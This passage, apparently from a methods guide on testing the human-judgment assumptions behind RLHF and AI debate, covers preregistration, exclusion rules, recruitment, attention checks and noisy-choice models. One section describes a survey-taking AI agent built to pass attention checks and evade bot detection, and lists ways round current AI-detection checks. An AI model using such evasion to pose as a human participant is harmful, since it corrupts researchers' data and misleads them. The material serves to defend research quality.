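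The order of exclusions can also affect who stays in the sample. Suppose a study removes people with less than 60% accuracy, and one participant gets 8 of 20 rushed answers and 50 of 80 slower ones right. Their accuracy is 58%, so they are removed. But if the researcher removes the rushed answers first, their accuracy is 62.5% and they stay.

Crüwell and Evans also recommend testing the model on simulated data. The researcher generates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to them, and checks whether it recovers those values. For example, this can show that a design can't distinguish a low β from a high lapse rate before the researcher recruits anyone. The template also has a section for things that could go wrong. There the researcher can specify another version of the model, or a different model, that should capture an important pattern in the data if the planned one misses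 it. The researcher can also specify a simpler analysis in case the planned one would take a month to compute.

### Ties and "can't tell" answers

How a study treats ties can reverse the direction of its result. Suppose that 100 people compare each pair. Between A and B, 50 choose A, 20 choose B and 30 answer "same". Between B and C, 50 choose B, 20 choose C and 30 answer "same". Between A and C, 74 choose A, 16 choose C and 10 answer "same".

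| Treatment of "same" | A over B | B over C | Predicted A over C | Observed A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 71% | 71% | 86% | 82% |
| Count half for each answer | 65% | 65% | 78% | 79% |

The first method suggests that A does worse against C than the formula predicts, and the second suggests that it does slightly better. Neither method is obviously right, because the formula does not account for ties.

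"Can't tell" answers cause a further problem if one condition discourages them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, and people who had it gave about a third as many correct answers as people who didn't.

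Suppose that 100 judges work alone and 100 have an adviser. Of those working alone, 36 are right, 24 are wrong and 40 can't tell. Of those with an adviser, 52 are right, 43 are wrong and 5 can't tell. Judges are more accurate alone if the researcher leaves out the "can't tell" answers (60% against 55%), but more accurate with an adviser if the researcher counts the share of all judges who are right (52% against 36%). The better measure depends on what the oversight algorithm would do when a judge can't tell, so the researcher should decide that before seeing which condition scores higher on each measure.

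### Weak plans and registered reports

Preregistering a study doesn't improve a poor measure. If participants interpret "helpful" differently, a preregistered analysis of their choices will still combine answers to different questions. A vague plan also leaves researchers most of their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Crüwell and Evans found preregistrations of modelling studies that specified only the general modelling approach.

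Registered reports address some of this. A journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is, as long as the researchers carry out the approved study. Reviewers can therefore object to a bad measure while the researchers can still change it, and the researchers have less reason to look for a significant result. Other researchers have proposed a version for modelling studies, which Crüwell and Evans support. In 2021, however, many psychology journals didn't offer registered reports.

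An ordinary preregistration depends on readers to check the paper against it. *Comparing dream to reality* compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans. All but two deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed every deviation. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of the studies in its small sample either followed the plan or disclosed all the changes. A deviation can improve a study, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but readers can't judge a deviation they don't know about.

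Researchers have some reason not to disclose deviations from a preregistered plan. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, found that 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that deviating from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said they had experienced this problem.

A time stamp is also weaker evidence when the data already exist, as they do when researchers test a preference model on a public RLHF dataset. In that case, the preregistered plan should state what the researchers already know about the data. The plan can't prove that they hadn't looked at the data, but Crüwell and Evans argue that its main purpose is to stop honest researchers from fooling themselves.

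### Objections from modellers

Some researchers who build models of behaviour consider preregistration a poor fit for their work, because they develop a model by trying it and changing it where it fails, and they can't list those changes in advance. Crüwell and Evans agree that developing a model is exploratory and hard to preregister, but they distinguish it from checking whether a finished model reproduces a known pattern, comparing it with a rival, or using it to measure something. Most tests of oversight assumptions do one of these other things. The regret model probably took some trial and error to develop, but once it existed, researchers could have preregistered how to compare it with partial return. A researcher who needs to develop and test a model with one dataset can develop it on half the participants, file a plan, and test it on the rest.

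Another objection is that robustness checks, which show whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses, serve modellers better than preregistration. Crüwell and Evans reply that researchers can choose which checks to report. If they run ten and publish only the six that supported the conclusion, readers will trust the result more than they should. Listing the checks in the preregistered plan prevents this.

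*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* raises the most fundamental objection, arguing that preregistration neither ensures statistical rigour nor is necessary for it. The validity of a p-value depends on the statistical procedure, and a preregistered plan can contain a bad one. For example, a plan might treat 50 choices from each of ten people as 500 independent observations. Following it would produce too many false positives, so departing from it to correct the error would improve the analysis.

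This is correct about what makes an analysis valid, but readers also need to know which procedure the researchers used, including the tests they would have run had the data looked different. A published paper rarely shows that. A preregistered plan is evidence of that procedure, though it still needs checking for mistakes.

Crüwell and Evans tried their template on an existing dataset to check an earlier finding about practice. In the earlier study, people who completed a fixed number of trials per block seemed to balance speed and accuracy better than people who worked for a fixed time. That study had compared the groups largely by eye, and the plots from this dataset looked similar to the original ones. But the preregistered test gave a Bayes factor of 1.18, meaning the data were almost equally likely whether or not the groups differed.

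### A preregistered test of debate

Liu and colleagues' study of detective-story debates is a useful case because the paper lists the changes to the plan. The researchers wanted to know whether a rhetorical trick moves verdicts towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right. Language models wrote debates about four mysteries, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect.

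Liu and colleagues used four tricks: organising later arguments around the facts in the opening speech (anchoring), repeating one faulty shortcut in reasoning (fallacy), verbosity, and professional-sounding jargon. For each story and trick, they produced two debates in which the culprit's accuser used the trick and two in which the opponent did. They also produced one debate without tricks per story, for a total of 17 debates per story and 68 overall. They prompted the models to change the style but keep the facts and accusations fixed.

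Each participant correctly answered a question about the task, judged a short practice debate, and then read one of the 68 debates without seeing the original story. Liu and colleagues analysed 369 of the 400 submissions. The judges were right about 52% of the time, so the debates did little to help them identify who was guilty.

The main analysis used the model

log-odds of choosing side A = a + bX

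where X is 1 if side A uses a trick, −1 if side B does, and 0 if neither does. The estimates were a = 0.448 and b = 0.366. The model therefore predicts that 69.3% of judges choose side A when it uses a trick and 52.0% when side B does. Half the difference is the average shift, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002).

| Debates | Judges | Chose side A | Model's prediction |
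|---|---|---|---|
| No trick | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A uses a trick | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B uses a trick | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Under the model, the trick-free figure should lie between the other two, but it was higher than both. When side B used tricks, verdicts moved 21 points towards B compared with the trick-free debates (roughly 8 to 34). When side A used them, verdicts moved 4 points away from A (anywhere from 17 points away to 9 towards). So the pooled shift may come entirely from one side. But there were only four trick-free debates, and one odd transcript could account for much of this asymmetry.

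No single trick had a significant effect, which is unsurprising given the low power of the separate tests.

| Trick | Shift in points | 95% interval | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |

The correction is Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of four p-values by 4, the next by 3 and so on, and keeps each corrected value at least as large as the one before it. The four effects also didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.956). The study therefore supports the claim that these tricks work on average, but it can't establish which ones work.

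### Which departures from the plan matter

The most important change was in who was excluded. The plan said that Liu and colleagues would exclude anyone who failed a comprehension check or an attention check, but didn't specify either check. In the study, people who failed the comprehension question twice couldn't continue. Afterward, the researchers excluded two people who couldn't recall what the story was about and 29 whose estimated reading speed was above 400 words per minute. The plan didn't mention a speed limit, though it was vague enough that the limit could count as an attention check.

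The limit of 400 words per minute comes from a published range of typical reading speeds. But the study's interface let people advance at up to 600, so a limit of 500 or 600 would have been just as easy to justify. The debate itself can also affect how fast people read, so excluding participants by reading speed is risky.

All the published analyses leave out these 31 people, but the assignment schedule can be used to estimate their possible effect. It assigned 160 people to tricks by each side, which implies that 23 of the 31 judged a debate containing a trick. If half of the 23 voted for the side using the trick, including them would reduce the shift from 8.6 to 8.0 points. The pooled result would lose significance only if at least 20 of them had voted against that side. The speed limit should have been set in advance, but it probably didn't create the finding.

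The dropped hypothesis is a more serious loss. Liu and colleagues had planned to test whether people and language models judge the debates differently. They collected the models' verdicts but left out the comparison, which they considered less central. In the published verdicts of six models, side A won 65% of the time when it used a trick and 15% when side B did. By the study's measure, that is a shift of 25 points, about three times the shift for people. But Liu and colleagues had used the same verdicts to select the debates, so the figure for models is too high. A fair comparison would need new debates or other models.

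The remaining changes matter little. The researchers paid a bonus of $0.50 for a correct verdict instead of $1, which may have reduced effort, but equally in every condition. They recruited in four stages instead of two to catch problems with data quality, and still stopped at 400 participants. They reported the effect in percentage points instead of as an odds ratio, but the appendix also gives the odds ratio, and the conclusion is the same. They also split a hypothesis about the individual tricks into two, and neither result was significant.

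The researchers seem to have planned the central comparison before they had all the results. While the experiments were still running, the project page *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* described moving the same advantage from one side to the other and checking whether the winner changes. The p-value of 0.002 is also low enough to allow for some flexibility in the analysis. Even if the researchers had tried ten analyses and reported the best, multiplying the p-value by ten to correct for this would give 0.02.

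### What the plan left open

The main model has no term for the story or the debate, although about five people judged each debate containing a trick. Their verdicts may be correlated, because one transcript can be more convincing than another. This probably doesn't threaten the result, since verdicts on the same debate would need a correlation of about 0.4 to make the result statistically insignificant.

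The small number of stories limits the conclusion more. If the true effect of the tricks varies between stories with a standard deviation of 5 points, having only four stories widens the interval for stories in general to roughly 1 to 16 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval runs from about −3 to 20. Both intervals are too narrow, because four stories are too few to estimate this variation well. The 8.6-point estimate is therefore much more reliable for these mysteries than for debate in general.

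How the debates were selected affects what the estimate means. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if the trick moved at least one language model towards the side using it and moved none away. This doesn't make a false positive among human judges more likely, because people played no part in the selection. But the 8.6 points come from tricks that had already worked on a model, so they are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary jargon or wordiness. Some versions may have passed because they were better arguments, which should persuade a judge. Selecting debates this way makes more sense for a worst-case question, since an AI debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked.

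Besides the main tests, Liu and colleagues ran about twenty exploratory tests. Chance alone would make about one of these significant, so their results are ideas to test in another study. For example, more confident judges followed the tricks slightly more often, and people familiar with detective stories did worse, both with p = 0.048.

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come entirely from two stories being easier. Swapping the speaking order within each story would have separated the effect of order from the effect of the story.

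Differences between the stories also complicate the paper's most practical suggestion, that judges should attend to physical evidence. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who relied on it did far better in the story of a stolen necklace (29 of 34 were right, against 4 of 16) but slightly worse in the story of a missing quarterback (12 of 19, against 31 of 41). In the other two stories, almost nobody mentioned physical evidence.

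The appendix on the plan gives the target of 400 people without a power calculation. That calculation would have shown that the four separate tests had low power. Testing only two tricks with the same number of people would have raised the power of each test to a little over 50%.

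## Recruiting participants and checking their attention

A study's judges have to resemble the people whose judgments the oversight algorithm will use. Those people might be trained annotators, experts or the general public, and an online panel resembles some of these groups much more than others.

### Whose judgments the algorithm uses

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or decide on the public's behalf how a system should behave. The role determines whom a study should recruit.

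| Role of the annotators | Whom the assumption is about | When an online panel can stand in |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Annotators whom the developer has selected and instructed | After similar selection and instruction |
| Give evidence about facts | People able to judge those facts | When the task needs no special knowledge |
| Give evidence about a community's views, or decide for the public | A representative sample | For a rough first estimate |

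OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when hiring. Untrained panel members would probably agree with the researchers less, so a poor result from a panel would be weak evidence about annotators like these. In work from 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. A panel is a better stand-in for these crowdworkers, although Anthropic did choose them for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues.

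Panel volunteers also differ from the public. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares answers from Prolific, a popular site for recruiting research participants, with those from samples matched to the US census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. It concludes that Prolific data can misrepresent some attitudes to AI.

A twenty-minute study can only show how people judge in their first twenty minutes, and annotators work under conditions that such a study doesn't reproduce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change which answers annotators prefer. If stress shifts most annotators' preferences in the same direction, collecting more labels will not average out the shift. There are no data on this hypothesis yet, and most public evidence of such strain is about people who label harmful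 content rather than people who compare ordinary answers.

### Choosing a platform

Platforms find participants in different ways. Prolific and Mechanical Turk each have their own pool, while Qualtrics, a survey company, recruits through other firms. CloudResearch offers several services, including one that lets researchers reach Mechanical Turk workers through quality filters. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to 2,729 people, who were either recruited through these four platforms or were university students.

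| Source | High-quality participants | Cost of each | Correlation between answers to a repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | $1.90 | 0.87 |
| CloudResearch (filtered Mechanical Turk) | 62% | $2.00 | 0.87 |
| Qualtrics | 53% | $8.17 | 0.88 |
| University students | 53% | Course credit | 0.69 |
| Mechanical Turk, unfiltered | 26% | $4.36 | 0.54 |

The standard was strict: among other things, participants had to pass at least four of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, and not describe their own answers as low quality. Even on Prolific, 14% described their answers that way. CloudResearch used the same workforce as Mechanical Turk, so its filters probably explain most of the gap between 26% on Mechanical Turk and 62% on CloudResearch.

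These percentages affect the budget. A study that needs 353 usable judges per condition, as in the earlier example of 60% against 70% accuracy, would have to recruit about 520 per condition from Prolific or 1,340 from unfiltered Mechanical Turk. Panel members also take many surveys. The median Prolific participant reported taking 170 in the past year, and the median CloudResearch participant 800. This experience makes them less like the public, but perhaps more like annotators, who also judge text for pay.

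Douglas and colleagues had no ties to any platform, which is unusual in this literature. Prolific's staff had earlier ranked Prolific first after switching off many of CloudResearch's filters. They added a second study with the filters on only after CloudResearch objected. A larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Direct panels, which manage their own members, gave the best data, followed by hybrids and then marketplaces that combine participants from many suppliers. Direct panels were also the cheapest per good response. But Prolific, a direct panel, funded the study and employs two of the researchers, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out.

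Gallup (2026) looked for 21 warning signs of careless answering on its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling, and on opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves. On Gallup's panel, 57% of people showed none of the signs and 3% showed four or more, compared with 38% and 18% on the opt-in panels. Gallup has an interest in this result because it was testing its own panel. Carelessness also varied much more between demographic groups on the opt-in panels, which is a more useful finding for experimenters. If younger annotators appear to have less stable preferences than older ones, for example, it may be because more of them were clicking at random.

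### What each check catches

The simplest attention check is an instructed-response item, such as a questionnaire row that tells the reader to select "strongly agree". People who fail one are more likely to rush, according to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*. But these items catch only severe inattention. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 94% of unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers passed one and 98% could multiply 3 by 4, although only 26% met the full standard.

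Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko proposed a harder version in 2009, the instructional manipulation check. Its instructions look routine but tell the participant, partway through, to ignore the question below and do something else. This check is needed because, as *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* explains, an experiment whose conditions differ by a few words works only if people read every word. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), far fewer people passed this check than passed two bogus items, statements that nobody should agree with. The harder check also discriminated best, though it came at the end of the study, when people may have been tired.

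Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. One participant, when asked whether all their friends are aliens, replied that we're all aliens if there is other life out there. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites an experiment in which some people gave the "wrong" answer to such items even after reading them aloud. On one panel in *Online panels in social science research* (2019), 78% of the people who passed an initial screener passed all four later checks, but so did 45% of those who failed it.

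Using several attention checks and allowing one mistake reduces the number of attentive people who are wrongly excluded. If an attentive person has a 97% chance of passing each of five independent checks, requiring all five excludes 14% of attentive people, while requiring at least four excludes fewer than 1%.

A comprehension check tests whether a participant has understood the task. An attention check would miss a judge who is attentive but thinks the aim is to pick the better speaker, and a comprehension check can catch this. Participants can still pass it and then stop trying. It also selects for ability. Knox and colleagues, for example, excluded 58 of their 143 participants based on a survey about the rules. If a developer's annotators could not pass the same test, the participants who remain are better judges than the annotators the assumption describes. Letting people reread the instructions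 and try again keeps more of them in the study.

Researchers can check reading times to identify participants who answer faster than anyone can read. A common rule is that data quality drops when people spend less than a second on each question. Taking longer is poor evidence of effort, because a participant may be doing something else. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, the median completion time was just over ten minutes on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, although data quality differed greatly between them.

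Repeating an item catches random answers, but it misses people who remember their first answer. It also misses people who follow a lazy rule, such as always choosing the answer on the left, unless the researcher swaps the sides when repeating the item. A study of whether preferences are stable should not use repeated items as an attention check. Even annotators who pass other checks contradict themselves, and excluding them would leave only participants who fit the assumption being tested.

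### Catch trials that select for the model

A catch trial is an item with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a correct answer and gibberish. Someone who chooses at random will pass one trial half the time, but four in a row only about 6% of the time.

Which answer counts as obvious can depend on the choice rule under test. Suppose 70 of 100 participants choose the more accurate answer, and pick either one equally often when both are equally accurate. The other 30 always choose the longer answer. Among pairs of equally accurate answers, participants choose the longer one 65% of the time, which is clear evidence of a bias towards length. The researcher then adds a catch trial that pairs a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and excludes everyone who fails. This removes all 30, so the remaining participants choose the longer answer 50% of the time and the bias disappears from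 the data. Those 30 people may have read every word, but they were excluded because they didn't choose as the preference model assumes.

Excluding participants who fail catch trials also makes people look less error-prone. Suppose half the participants have β = 1, half have β = 0.3, and all must pass four catch trials in which the options differ in value by 4. About 93% of the first half will stay in the study, but only 35% of the second. For pairs that differ in value by 1, these exclusions raise the single β that best fits the pooled choices from 0.63 to 0.79. A developer who used the higher figure would trust each comparison too much.

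A safer catch trial checks whether participants read the answers, without depending on how they choose between them. For instance, both answers could contain a sentence telling the participant to choose the answer on the left. If a study needs trials with an obviously better option, the researcher can keep them in the data and use them to estimate how often people lapse, instead of excluding everyone who gets one wrong.

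### Excluding people after treatment

Excluding participants who fail an attention check can also create a spurious difference between conditions. Suppose 100 people judge a long debate and 100 judge a short one. Each group contains 70 careful readers, who are right 80% of the time, and 30 weak readers, who are right 50% of the time. The debate's length doesn't affect anyone's verdict. If a check asks what the debate was about, and more weak readers fail it after the long debate than after the short one, excluding them makes the long-debate group look more accurate.

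| | Long debate | Short debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all 100 people | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Weak readers who fail the check | 20 | 5 |
| People who remain | 80 | 95 |
| Accuracy of those who remain | 76.3% | 72.1% |

The long debate now appears to help by 4 points. A larger sample would eventually make this false effect statistically significant rather than remove it.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had excluded people for failing a check given after the treatment. They show that this is unsafe even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each condition. If ten weak readers fail after the long debate and ten careful readers fail after the short one, perhaps because they took a badly worded question literally, excluding them leaves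 accuracy at 73.3% in one condition and 70.0% in the other.

Aronow and colleagues repeated an experiment on public support for using nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of destroying a terrorist laboratory, while a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. The original researchers excluded people who could not say whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally, moderately or much more effective. They found that support for a nuclear strike rose steeply as the conventional strike's chance fell, with a clear majority only at 45%. Aronow and colleagues kept all 2,733 of their participants and found practically the same support at 70% as at 45%. Many of the people who failed the check had considered 70% much worse than 90%, so the check had removed them for a judgment that was part of what the experiment studied.

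It is best to run attention checks before assigning participants to conditions, so that the condition cannot affect who fails. However, the results apply only to the kind of person who passes.

Some checks, such as whether a judge read the debate, have to come later. The main analysis should then keep everyone, so that it estimates the effect of giving people a debate to judge, including people who skim it. This is usually what a developer needs to know. Keeping everyone lowers statistical power. If a tenth of the participants in each condition answer at random, a true difference shrinks by 10% and the study needs about 23% more people to compensate. Researchers can also report the analysis with exclusions as a robustness check.

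A researcher who wants to know the effect on attentive people can calculate bounds for those who would pass the check whichever debate they saw. In the example, 20% fail after the long debate and 5% after the short one. In the worst case, these groups don't overlap, and only 75 in every 100 people would pass in both conditions. Up to 5 of the 80 who passed after the long debate may therefore be people who would have failed after the short one. Removing 5 correct verdicts gives the lowest possible accuracy, 74.7%, and removing 5 wrong ones gives the highest, 81.3%. Up to 20 of the 95 who passed after the short debate may be people who would have failed after the long one, so the range there is 64.7% to 91.3%. The effect of the long debate could be anything from −17 to +17 points, before allowing for sampling error.

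These bounds are too wide to help in choosing a method, but they show that the 4-point difference is weak evidence. If only 3% had failed in one condition and 1% in the other, the bounds would have been about 4 points apart.

### Answers written by AI

Researchers who use attention checks assume that a careful answer comes from a careful person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three ways this can be wrong. A person may use a language model to help answer, someone may have an AI agent complete the survey from a link, or agents may hold accounts on a panel and take part in studies without any human help.

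There is plenty of evidence that participants get help from AI. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to their laboratory. They also cite a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of participants used a language model despite being asked not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

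Typing records give a lower figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed 928 Prolific participants from mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, so removing low scorers would not have excluded them. In simulations, cheating at this rate shrank effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%.

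A judge who pastes a debate into a chatbot may give the researcher the chatbot's verdict instead of their own. If some judges do this in every condition, the conditions will look more alike. Paid RLHF annotators may also use chatbots at work, so a study sample with no AI-assisted answers shows how people judge on their own but may not show how a developer's annotators produce their labels.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes whole surveys. It used a prompt of about 500 words and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The agent was given an invented age, income, education and political party. It remembered its earlier answers, moved the mouse, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes. Westwood tested it on 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed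 10 of the 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of requests meant to expose machines, such as reciting the US Constitution, which few people could do.

The agent also identified the purpose of a study on attacking democracies 85% or 96% of the time, depending on the condition. Such an agent might produce whatever result the researcher seems to expect, so fake participants can create a false effect as well as hide a real one.

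Estimates of how many AI agents take part in studies conflict. The ten-platform study found them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else, and even those looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots than AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent failed and people online failed at the same rate as people in person, agents made up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst.

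Both estimates have weaknesses. The ten-platform study used Prolific's own detector. In a trial, that detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people, but four of the five AI systems were ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, not designed to evade it. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. The higher estimates may include real people, because someone who gets help from a chatbot or reads English poorly could fail a test for AI. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who took surveys for the money.

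Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a panel that tracks its members over time. That seems right for 2025 and is another reason to prefer a direct panel. Tracking members protects less against a real member with a good record who hands the work to an agent.

The Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* lists checks that researchers now use against these problems. Most have an obvious way around them.

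| Check | Passing rule | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a video | Type four numbers that appear one after another | People who use AI only for the other questions |
| Typing record | No pasting, and no jump of more than 50 characters without keystrokes | People who retype a chatbot's answer; agents that imitate typing |
| Typing speed | Median gap between keystrokes above 75 milliseconds | An agent that types more slowly |
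| AI-text detector | Estimated likelihood of AI text below 0.5 | AI use on multiple-choice questions |
| Address and device | No duplicates, and a location in the right country | One agent on one ordinary account |

Westwood's agent viewed one still image from a video every three seconds, so it might miss a number that appeared briefly, but its maker could easily have it take stills more often. Typing records also raise privacy questions. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record how participants enter text but never the sensitive information they type, and to ensure that checks of internet addresses comply with EU data-protection rules.

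*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more durable approach, two-stage recruitment. Researchers run a short baseline study, apply all their checks there, and invite only the people who did well to the main experiment. Screening people before they enter a condition also avoids the bias from excluding them after treatment. But the invited group will be more careful than the full panel, and possibly more careful than a developer's annotators, so researchers should report how many people they screened out and why.

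### Replacing participants with language models

Even if agents can pass for participants, researchers testing oversight assumptions have a specific reason not to save money by simulating the whole sample. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predict and simulate people's choices between gambles. The models' answers matched expected value theory more closely than people's real choices did. That theory holds that people pick the gamble with the highest average payout. A study of Boltzmann rationality with simulated participants would therefore tend to support the assumption even if real people violate it.

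Such errors are hard to notice because people make them too. Ryan Liu and colleagues found that the models interpreted people's decisions much as human observers do, and that both assume people act rationally. A simulated answer can therefore look convincing to a researcher and still be wrong about what people would do.

Those models are old now, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily make the same errors as people. The ten-platform study's researchers gave their survey to three chatbots in 2026, and the chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. In one of the political experiments that Westwood repeated, 23% of people neither favoured nor opposed the policy, while Westwood's agent gave that answer less than 1% of the time. Westwood was trying to produce believable individuals, not an accurate population, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. But the agent's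 answers would have badly misled a researcher who wanted to know how often people have no real preference between two answers.

Simulated judges aren't always more rational than people, so a simple correction won't fix them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate did not help weaker AI models correct their judgments, and in the detective-story debates, rhetorical tricks seemed to sway models more than people.

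Agreement on average results is also weak evidence that a model works like a person. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent repeat a reading experiment in which participants build a sentence by choosing each next word. The agent's data closely resembled human data on the standard measures, but a classifier could still distinguish them.

Simulated participants can help researchers find confusing instructions or errors in the survey software before they pay human participants. Before using simulated answers as evidence about people, a researcher would have to compare them with human answers to the same kind of item, including items that people get wrong. That would mean running much of the human study anyway.

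## Modelling noisy choices

Participants who pass every attention check still sometimes choose the answer they value less. Every preference model therefore includes an assumption about how often people make errors and on which items. If 70% of choices favour answer A, the other 30% may come from slips, lapses, changes of mind or people who prefer B. A researcher who assumes the wrong explanation will get the wrong β, and may reject a sound theory or accept a false one.

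### Four accounts of error

Psychologists and economists have proposed several formulas for the probability that someone chooses the better of two options. In the table, d is the difference in value between the options, t is a fixed error rate, and λ is the share of choices on which the person lapses.

| Account | Probability of choosing the better option | When errors occur |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)) | Mostly on close choices |
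| Constant error, or tremble | 1 − t | Equally often on close and easy choices |
| Random preference | Share of the person's possible rankings that put it first | Never, if all the rankings agree |
| Lapses plus Boltzmann noise | λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−βd)) | Mostly on close choices, but on at least λ/2 of easy ones |

Boltzmann noise is the usual assumption in RLHF. The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the same rule to choices among more than two options. Economists often use a similar model called white noise, which adds a random error with a bell-shaped distribution to the difference in value between the options before the person chooses.

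The constant error comes from *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994). Earlier tests of economic theories mostly counted the answers that agreed with each theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. To use all the answers, Camerer and Harless needed a probability for those that didn't fit a theory. They assumed that people know what they prefer but make a mistake with the same probability on every question.

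Random preference treats the variation as a change in what the person wants. Loomes and Sugden (1995) developed it in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* as an alternative to the other two accounts. Each person has a set of possible rankings and draws one at random for each decision. An annotator might want brevity on one prompt and detail on the next, and make no mistake on either. The account is so flexible that some sets of rankings even reproduce preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Braga showed this in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, but those sets were hard to justify.

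The accounts differ most when one option is slightly but obviously better. Suppose two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, which lowers its value by 0.1. With β = 2, Boltzmann noise predicts that people will choose the misspelt answer 45% of the time. A constant error rate of 10% predicts 10%, and random preference predicts zero, since nobody's ranking puts the misspelt answer first.

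Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, ran this kind of test with gambles, asking each question twice. The constant error model generally did badly. White noise predicted more choices of plainly worse gambles than people made, while random preference could not explain the few that did occur. Adding a small tremble to random preference would explain those few, and Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, later compared various combinations. Other patterns in the 1998 data contradicted all three error models when they were combined with expected utility theory, which holds that people weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

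### The same data can refute or support a theory

Suppose a person can choose between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, this divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four but cannot change which option is better.

Suppose that 70% of people choose the $30 option in the original version and 55% choose it in the version with smaller chances. If people follow expected utility theory with a constant error rate, the two percentages should be equal, so the drop is evidence against the theory. The same is true under random preference, because any ranking that a person might draw favours the $30 option in both versions or in neither. But with Boltzmann noise, 70% implies that βd is 0.85 in the original version. The smaller chances reduce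 βd to a quarter of that, 0.21, so expected utility theory predicts the drop to 55%.

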